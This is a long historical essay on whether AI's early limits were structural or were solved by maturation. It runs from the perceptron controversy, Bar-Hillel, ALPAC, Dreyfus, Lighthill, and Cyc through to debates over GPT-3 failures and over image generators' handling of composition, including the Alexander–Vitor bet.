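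Backpropagation came without Rosenblatt's guarantee, because training can settle on weights that are better than those nearby but not the best possible. Minsky and Papert had thought that a powerful convergence theorem might rescue multilayer networks, but researchers went ahead without one. Pennisi reports in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* that by the late 1980s, universities such as Caltech were turning away graduate students who wanted to study neural networks.

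### How a theorem became a verdict

Results about one architecture came to count against all the others. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival programme of rules and symbols, and its need for legitimacy. If neural networks were a dead end, symbolic AI was the only serious way to build an intelligent machine. Papert later wrote that the field had used the book "as a proof that neural nets were universally bad", although much of it described what perceptrons could do.

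The timing makes it hard to blame the book alone. Olazaran's interviews show that two of the three main groups had left the field by about 1966. Widrow had moved to adaptive antennas and filters, where the 1960 learning rule worked very well. The Stanford Research Institute group had hired one of Minsky's students and started work on a robot. Minsky's objections had been circulating since the late 1950s and may have influenced some of these decisions, but by 1969 few people were left to answer the book. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

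Money was another cause. The armed forces supported both camps at first, and Communications of the ACM notes that Minsky's early work also had Navy funding. The large sums later came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which backed symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding for the Navy, told Olazaran that his office could offer grants of $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Minsky and Papert did care about the competition for funds. Papert admitted in 1988 that there was "some hostility" behind their research, partly because they thought work on neural networks was a waste of money and effort.

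Hardware also favoured symbolic AI, which ran on digital computers that were improving quickly, while the early neural networks depended on motors and other analogue devices for their weights. Exaggerated publicity explains less of the decline of neural networks than people often assume, because symbolic AI received plenty of it too. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he denied saying it.

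Olazaran goes further and argues that technical superiority cannot explain how a controversy ends, because it is the outcome that establishes which side was superior. His own interviews make this hard to accept in full. Widrow said that the failure to train several layers was the main reason for leaving the field. Nils Nilsson, of the Stanford Research Institute group, gave the same explanation for the field's decline in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*. The obstacle was real, and researchers did not need a theorem to run into it. Olazaran is more convincing on why so many people later assumed that the unsolved problem could not be solved.

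### Time and computing power, or a new method

On the maturation view, the perceptron was an early version of a method that works. Modern networks still add up weighted signals, and training still adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Neural networks now recognise faces and translate speech, as Rosenblatt predicted. The Mark I had 512 adjustable weights, and Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, has more than 100 million times as many parameters. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist quoted in Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, gave up on neural networks in the 1980s for lack of computing power, which he considers the biggest difference between then and now. Minsky had dropped his early work on random networks after deciding that the idea was either bad or would need thousands or millions of neurons, which he could not afford. In 1970, Block asked for patience, calling the simple perceptron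 "a temporary handhold" that its critics had mistaken for the final structure.

A structural critic can answer that Minsky and Papert were right about the machine they studied, and that a faster or larger copy would have failed in the same way. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, thought building a large machine in the 1960s would have been pointless even with the money to do it. Progress required hidden layers that could learn, units with smooth outputs instead of hard thresholds, and a different training procedure. Rosenblatt had said that something more advanced in principle was necessary.

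The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts. They differ on whether a multilayer network with backpropagation is a mature form of the perceptron or a replacement for it, and the four inequalities cannot settle that. The inequalities also gave researchers in 1969 no basis for deciding whether to keep working on multilayer networks. Researchers had to rely on Block's optimism and Minsky and Papert's intuition, neither of which had been proved.

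## Rule-based AI and early machine translation

While work on neural networks stalled in the 1960s, most AI researchers pursued symbolic AI, writing by hand the knowledge their programs needed. This approach worked on small problems almost from the start. Its builders held the maturation view of their own method, expecting more rules, better search and faster computers to extend it to large problems.

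### Ten-year predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a conference banquet that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the published version of the talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) also predicted that by then a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They expected machines to handle, "in a visible future", every kind of problem people had applied their minds to (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

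Their confidence came from programs they had helped to write. The Logic Theorist (1956) proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It used *heuristic search*, which treats a problem as a branching set of possible steps and uses rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose which branches to explore. The General Problem Solver (1957) compared the current situation with the goal, picked an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained. It could solve various logic puzzles, but only if someone had first described them in the right terms. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell came to focus on the inflexibility that kept these early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

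Researchers kept making bold forecasts for a while. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

Machine translation had an early success in 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought that practical translation in some fields might be three to five years away. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that worldwide spending on machine translation research rose from about $10,000 in 1952 to about $3 million in 1958. Erwin Reifler, who ran a large group in Seattle, said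 in 1957 that researchers would soon solve the remaining linguistic problems for several important languages.

### "The box was in the pen"

In 1952, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of the decade, he was its best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his 1960 survey, he used a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

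"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have different words for the two. Every reader immediately picks the enclosure, because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun in both senses and either sense fits the sentence equally well. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make this choice, unless someone added an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

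Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea from a 1949 memorandum by Warren Weaver, which had launched much of the research. Weaver thought a computer could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that the text doesn't contain. A fixed association between neighbouring words can easily mislead. If a program links "pen" to "inkstand", it will choose the writing instrument both in "The pen was in the inkstand", where that is correct, and in "The inkstand was in the pen", where it is wrong.

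Colleagues usually replied that someone could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical" because it would require a universal encyclopedia. He thought even that would not be enough, because no encyclopedia could list every fact that people can infer. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might in principle do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it draw the right inferences at the right time.

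Bar-Hillel also explained why the field looked closer to its goal than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations if most of its words have several English equivalents. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 translations remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and nearly all the work seems finished. But the words it has settled are the easy ones, and Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the problem to take many times the effort of the first 80%, with a few per cent beyond any conceivable effort.

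This is a structural argument, but it is less sweeping than its title suggests. Bar-Hillel thought that a machine working with a human editor could soon produce good translations commercially. He also wrote that machines would never translate consistently well unless their programs let them learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". He thought researchers overrated statistics about text, and he didn't expect the learning to come from them. By 1962, he was writing that the field had reached an impasse and probably needed "a radical change in the whole approach". Oettinger (1963), who led Harvard's translation research, broadly agreed with the critique.

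### The ALPAC report

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964 to advise the US government, studied the cost of translation and the demand for it. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, defined machine translation as translation without human help. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee found there had been no such translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The committee also found that machine output corrected by people took longer and cost more than ordinary human translation, and that the country had no shortage of translators.

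The report was only 34 pages long, but Hutchins (1996) notes that some of its twenty appendices were as influential as the main text, especially an evaluation by the psychologist John Carroll. Readers in Carroll's study found machine translations harder to understand and less faithful to the original than human ones.

ALPAC recommended research in computational linguistics and better tools for human translators, and it did not say that machine translation was impossible. But American agencies stopped most of their funding for machine translation, and the field there took more than a decade to recover. Locke (1975) still wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers "cannot predict meaning". Some rule-based systems became useful in narrow areas. From the late 1970s, for example, a Canadian program called Météo translated weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and predictable wording.

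### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the criticism to symbolic AI as a whole. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) traced the field's optimism to its early successes and to a belief, which he rejected, that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that belief were true, a program that proves easy theorems would be good evidence that a larger program could do everything else.

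Dreyfus argued that people rely on abilities that nobody had managed to express as rules. A strong chess player feels that one part of the board matters before working out any moves. People also separate the essential from the inessential and tolerate ambiguity without first resolving it. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and thought that computers could handle two of them, roughly rote association and simple formal problems. He expected that complex games such as chess, and open-ended activities such as understanding language, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain.

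AI researchers were not impressed by Dreyfus's criticism. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is a long and scornful reply, part of which deals with the charge that Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. Dreyfus had mocked the chess programs of the time, and in 1967 he lost to one called Mac Hack.

Bar-Hillel's most lasting argument was that early success does not show that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits him with naming the mistaken assumption the "first step fallacy". Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared AI researchers to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on the way to the moon.

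The warning is sound, but it doesn't show which AI projects it applies to. We know that climbing a tree will not get us to the moon because we know how far away the moon is and that trees stop growing. For AI, the critic has to give a separate reason to expect a gap. Bar-Hillel's reason was the need for unstated knowledge, and it has held up well for rule-based systems. Dreyfus's reason for doubting chess programs has not held up. The programs improved gradually until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Dreyfus could still fairly say that Deep Blue played nothing like a person, since it examined around 200 million positions a second.

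### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess the field. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), divided research into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted largely of building robots and general problem-solvers. Lighthill saw value in the first two but little in the bridge, where he thought results had fallen far short of the promises.

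Lighthill blamed much of the failure on the *combinatorial explosion*. If each position in a game allows 30 moves, looking two moves ahead means considering 900 sequences, and looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion. To see one move further, a program needs a computer 30 times as fast. Programs that worked on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones. Lighthill thought programs had succeeded mainly when people had built in detailed knowledge of a particular subject.

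In a 1974 review, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected that Lighthill had left no place for AI as a science in its own right, one that studies how any system can solve problems and achieve goals. Researchers had also known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and much of their work was finding ways around it. Chess programs, for example, can use a technique called alpha-beta pruning to skip lines of play that one side would never allow. In the best case, it reduces those 590 trillion sequences to about 50 million and still finds the same move.

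McCarthy still complained that much AI work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and announces it without explaining what anyone has learned. The Council cut back its support for AI at all but a few universities. Lighthill was right that general search would not be enough for realistic problems, but the combinatorial explosion was less of a fixed barrier than he suggested.

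### Expert systems

By the 1970s many researchers had drawn the same lesson about knowledge and built *expert systems*, programs containing hundreds or thousands of rules taken from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, advised doctors on serious infections. One of its rules treated a bacterium being gram-negative (a result of a standard stain test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen as evidence of strength 0.6 that it belonged to the group *Bacteroides*. If another rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. It worked backwards from a possible diagnosis to the rules that could establish it, then to the facts those rules required, and asked the doctor for any facts it could not infer.

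Rule-based systems could work very well. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's treatment plans acceptable, a slightly higher share than for any of the Stanford faculty members in the comparison. Another expert system, XCON, checked and completed customers' orders at the computer maker DEC and reportedly saved the company $40 million a year.

The rules in expert systems were correct for the cases they were written for, but the programs had no way to recognise other cases. Researchers called this *brittleness*. McCarthy noted that MYCIN, given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of fluid loss long before then. A system for skin diseases could diagnose measles in a rusty car if the user reported reddish spots. Adding a rule for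 each exception made the systems harder to maintain, and two expert systems could seldom share knowledge because each simplified the world differently.

### Cyc, a forty-year test

Douglas Lenat had written programs that made promising discoveries in mathematics but then stopped producing new ones. He concluded that they contained too little knowledge about the world, so in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense. Cyc was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed.

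In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out a plan for about a decade of work. A one-volume encyclopedia has roughly 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and encoding it at one paragraph per person per day would take about 150 person-years. The team would also encode the unstated knowledge needed to understand each article. For example, a reader of "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" must know that Wellington was still alive, that news of famous people travels, and that a man can care about the death of an enemy. Lenat (1995) gives simpler examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

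The plan, which Lenat compared to priming a pump, depended on Cyc eventually containing enough knowledge to learn by reading and later by running its own experiments. Each article at first required dozens of new common-sense entries, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles.

Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, a long and openly hostile history of the project, collects the dates that Lenat gave over the years.

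| Year | Assertions in Cyc | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About 1 million | Enough knowledge to learn by reading by 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million, re-entered in a new language | Learning on its own within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all of humanity's knowledge by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | The pump was 95% primed |

Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, which took around $200 million and 2,000 person-years, but it never learned to read on its own. Lack of knowledge alone does not explain this, at least by Lenat's own estimate, because he had said that Cyc had nearly enough knowledge to do so when it had half as many assertions.

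One obstacle was reasoning. Cyc's logical language could express beliefs about other people's beliefs, but no procedure can find every valid conclusion in a language that expressive. The team wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs to get answers in a reasonable time. The most general one was so slow that they switched it off in 2010.

Reading was the larger obstacle. By the late 1990s, Cyc could turn its logical statements into stiff English, but turning ordinary English into logic remained unreliable. Cyc needed common sense to understand sentences, yet it was supposed to acquire much of that common sense by reading. In a 2006 experiment, a system searched for new facts and checked them against Cyc, and human reviewers judged only about half of the resulting sentences correct.

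Cyc found paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could search for patients who met certain conditions and see the logical steps behind each answer. Liu cites Lenat's figure that 95% of the assertions used in that project were already in Cyc, which suggests that general knowledge can be reused in a specialised field. But Liu found no sign that Cyc did better than ordinary database and expert-system software, and Cyc never competed on public benchmarks. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained that the company published too little for anyone to judge the system. Cyc's private work may have been better than its public record, but one would expect more evidence of that after forty years.

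### Learning the knowledge from text

Machine translation improved when researchers stopped writing most of the rules by hand. In the late 1980s, a group at IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate how words and phrases correspond. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). P(*e*) is how likely *e* is as a piece of English, and P(*f* | *e*) is how likely *f* is as a translation of *e*.

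Learned probabilities can settle the meaning of "pen". Suppose that the word means a writing instrument 95% of the time and a playpen 5% of the time, but that a mention of a playpen is 100 times as likely as a mention of a writing pen to describe a toy box inside it. The odds are then 5 × 100 to 95, or about five to one in favour of the playpen. The early statistical systems looked at too few words to do this reliably. Large neural networks use the whole passage, and they have indirectly learned a good deal about the sizes and uses of things from large amounts of text. Current language models correctly translate Bar-Hillel's sentence and new ones of the same kind, such as one about a sheep in a pen.

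Weaver and Bar-Hillel were therefore both partly right. The surrounding words are enough to work out what an ambiguous word means, but only for a reader with background knowledge, and a machine can get much of that knowledge from other text. Bar-Hillel was right that machines would need to learn, but he underestimated how much they could learn from text.

The maturation view did hold for parts of symbolic AI. Deep Blue is one example, and another is William McCune's theorem prover, which in 1996 settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s. Chess and algebra have exact rules, so a faster computer and better search can make up for a lack of everyday knowledge. In translation and common sense, where most of the relevant facts go unstated, four decades of adding rules did not produce the expected turning point. In a 2019 essay on the power of computation, Sutton treats such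 cases as examples of a general pattern.

Some critics concluded that machines could never do these tasks, which their arguments did not show. In 1962 Bar-Hillel wrote that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were more open to neural networks, but argued in 1988 that a network would probably require human-like needs and a human-like body to generalise as people do. Translation and much everyday knowledge turned out not to require such needs or such a body.

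Lenat made the opposite mistake about methods by long dismissing neural networks as an attempt to get knowledge about the world without the work of gathering it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with him that useful AI needs a great deal of such knowledge. In his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, Lenat acknowledged that chatbots such as ChatGPT often understood ordinary language better than Cyc did, and hoped that they could translate English into Cyc's logic so that Cyc could finally start to read.

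## Word meaning and image composition: specific failures put to later models

By training on text, large language models learned much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat's team had tried to write down by hand. Around 2020, critics argued that this knowledge was shallower than it looked, and published prompts that the models got wrong. Anyone can try the same prompts on a newer model, so these claims about limits are unusually easy to check.

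### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) claimed that a model cannot learn meaning from form alone. They based this claim on their definitions of the two terms. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey by using the expression. Intents concern something outside language, and understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A model that learns only from text receives many expressions but none of the intents paired with them.

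In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

O passes as B in small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A is supplying the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O cannot connect the words to any objects, so it can no longer pass as B.

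Bender and Koller argued that giving O more text would make no difference, because people constantly say new things and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This seems to be the weakest step in their argument. Instead of memorising replies, a learner that doesn't know what words refer to might work out regularities behind the messages, for example that ropes pull things and that sticks can have sharp ends, and apply them to a message it has never seen.

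To get a sense of how O would do, Bender and Koller tried the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. They asked it to continue a story in which a survivalist advises someone who has only sticks and is running from a bear. One continuation recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also prompted it with "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations answered seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

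The claim about arithmetic was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had reported in May that GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text, scored 100% on two-digit addition when the prompt included solved examples. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears.

Whether this answers the philosophical argument depends on which part of the argument is meant. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the debate, describes "sometimes outright confusion" about the claim, which may arise partly because the claim has two parts. The first follows from the definition of meaning. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a model with access only to language lacks it, however well the model performs. Bender and Koller accepted the odd consequence that if a program could learn to translate accurately from separate collections of text in two languages,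 accurate translation would not require understanding.

The second part is a prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Later models have made this much less plausible, but most do not test it properly because they have also learned from images, human ratings or the results of running code. Bender and Koller allowed that such data could teach some meaning. They partly conceded the same for collections of computer code, which often include tests that pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. But ordinary text contains many similar pairs, such as sums with their answers, so it is hard to say which real models the argument covers.

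### GPT-3's failures, tried again

Marcus and Davis (2020) relied more on examples. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they argued that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had a poor grasp of reality. They published all their tests separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran 157 tests for them, most at two settings. One setting always produced GPT-3's most likely continuation, and the other added some randomness.

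In one of Marcus and Davis's prompts, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had written the prompts to be difficult and thrown out any that a game based on GPT-3 answered well. The list is good evidence that GPT-3 could fail in these ways, but it gives almost no indication of how often it did.

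In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 some of the prompts that earlier models had failed. He reported in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2, depending on how strictly one marked the answers. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four right and earned half a point for a fifth. Alexander also tried a similar new example alongside each prompt, in case OpenAI had taught the model the published ones. He thought Marcus might still be right that the models lacked some human kind of intelligence, but that none of these examples showed it, since the next model or two usually got them right.

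Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by rerunning 80 examples, including ones GPT-3 had originally got right. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, and some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but gave five in 2022. Alexander had retested only failures, so he could not have found correct answers that had become wrong.

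This is a serious flaw in his method, because GPT-3's answers varied so much. In 2020 its answer at one setting was to saw the door in half, while at the other it sensibly suggested taking the table apart. Anyone who retested only the first answer could easily have seen progress in a model that had not changed. The rerun by Davis and Marcus is also weak evidence, because it used one setting where the original used two, and with 80 prompts a difference of five points could easily be chance.

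GPT-4 did much better in 2023. One reader gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and judged every answer correct. It did equally well on a couple of reworded versions. By then the prompts were famous, and some people suspected OpenAI of fixing known failures one at a time. A 2022 blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, had raised this possibility after GPT-3 stopped inventing explanations for a meaningless correlation and began giving the same sensible answer every time.

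Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, had already argued that the exact wording of his prompts did not matter, only whether "the general phenomena" persisted. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected the same thing. Both thought a new model would fix many old errors and make new ones, but they disagreed about whether the new errors would have the same cause, which a list of errors alone cannot show.

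### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

In a 2022 paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, the natural language processing researcher Samuel Bowman argued that researchers trying to counter hype often cite the failures of old or weak models as if they were facts about the best current technology. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Other researchers kept citing this result as evidence of how language systems behave, although newer systems coped far better.

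Bowman thought that if experts deny that systems can do things they plainly can, people may stop listening when the same experts warn about biased or unreliable software, and society may prepare too little for more capable systems. Bender and Koller's remark about "any pure LM" is a fairly clear example, since it generalizes from five continuations by one small model to every model of that type. The experiment was fine, and a claim limited to GPT-2 would still be true.

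### DALL-E 2 and the arrangement of objects

A similar argument about images began in April 2022, when OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. It was very good at styles and single objects but poor at *compositionality*, which here means combining the parts of a scene as the description specifies. Asked for a red cube on a blue cube, it might produce a blue cube on a red one.

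DALL-E 2 combined two kinds of network. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images to judge how well a text and an image match. A diffusion model learned to recover images from random noise, and CLIP's representation of the text guided it towards a matching picture. A system can match most captions to the right photographs by recognising the objects, without working out which object is on top.

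Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 deliberately difficult descriptions and generated ten images for each. Five of the descriptions produced at least one completely correct image, but none produced ten. One description had a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. The images more or less included all three animals and the rope, but none showed more than one of the relationships between them correctly.

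Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran a more systematic test with much simpler descriptions. They chose 15 relations, eight physical (such as "in" and "under") and seven involving an agent (such as "pushing" and "helping"). For each relation, they made five descriptions by picking objects or characters at random, and they collected 18 images per description, 1,350 in total. They then asked 169 people to select the images that matched the descriptions. On average, people selected 22% of the images, 17% for physical relations and 28% for relations involving an agent.

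Acceptance rates varied widely between prompts. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but failed to draw a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from training on many similar pictures, and that it had not learned the relations themselves. They suggested that the cause was structural, because word order entered the system only as a weak signal in CLIP's text network and could easily be lost in later processing. Among other changes, they proposed networks that can multiply signals together within a single layer.

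Results in tests like these depend heavily on the scoring rule. If every image had an independent 22% chance of being right, a set of ten would include at least one correct image about 92% of the time. That system would satisfy a designer who wants one good picture but would be useless to someone who needs every picture to be right, a distinction Marcus and colleagues also made.

### The Alexander bet

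Alexander had written that he expected these problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought that solving them would require an internal model of the world and would be about as hard as solving AI as a whole. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five descriptions:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
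- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best available model got at least three of the five right in every detail, given ten attempts at each. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

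Three months later Alexander, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, announced that Google's Imagen had passed the tests with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not generate people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Many readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

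| Images made | Best model tried | Descriptions passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 or 3, depending on the judge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4, depending on the judge |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that he had won. The best-of-ten rule was generous to Alexander, as Vitor later said, but he did not need it. He was wrong about the timing, though, because the problems took years to fix rather than months.

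Scale alone may not explain the result. OpenAI attributed much of DALL-E 3's improvement to more detailed training captions, many of them written by another model. It says GPT-4o's image generator is part of ChatGPT's main model and is autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. DALL-E 2 used diffusion and a separate text network. People who blamed DALL-E 2's design can point to this change, but the new design is still a neural network trained on a great deal of data, and Vitor had expected the solution to be far harder than that.

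### Old prompts and fresh ones

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered composition. He wrote that developers can train a model on any prompt that has circulated publicly and produce extra examples to fix a specific known problem. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Marcus blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs" and predicted that people would still easily find such failures in late 2027.

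New prompts can show whether a developer has fixed only the known examples, but only if they are about as hard as the old ones. If OpenAI had only trained GPT-4o on Alexander's five scenes, the model should do noticeably worse on new scenes with as many objects and equally odd relationships, whereas if it had improved in general, it should do about equally well on both. The stage prompt can't distinguish between these possibilities because it is much harder than anything in the bet. Alexander found the same kind of failure when he added more details to his own scenes, and compared it to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

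In another test, which is a fairer comparison, Marcus asked GPT-4o for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, and the model got it right. This is only one picture, but it is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI had patched only the five scenes.

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more carefully with DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They first reused Conwell and Ullman's 75 descriptions, rewording 25 to get past OpenAI's content filters. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%.

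They then took 30 descriptions and swapped the two things in each, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. The words stayed the same, but the scene was often much stranger. DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the swapped versions, especially for "chasing", "in" and "on". It did about equally well for "near" and "touching", where swapping does not change the meaning. It also did poorly on most of 60 new descriptions that combined two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

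The improvement on the old prompts was real, but it did not carry over fully to unusual scenes. Fu and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 3 depended on how common a scene was in its training data, but their direct evidence is thin. They used a language model to estimate how likely each description was, and these estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's judgements. Bowman's warning also applies here, because Fu and colleagues drew conclusions about "the current generation" of models but tested only one image generator, which dated from 2023.

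An image generator has since drawn a well-known test scene correctly. Marcus had used "horse rides astronaut" as a test since 2022, because image generators tended to put the astronaut on the horse. In June 2025 he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 got it wrong all four times. In April 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, posted a picture made with OpenAI's new ChatGPT Images 2.0 that shows a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The astronaut's toes grip oddly, but all the figures are in the right positions.

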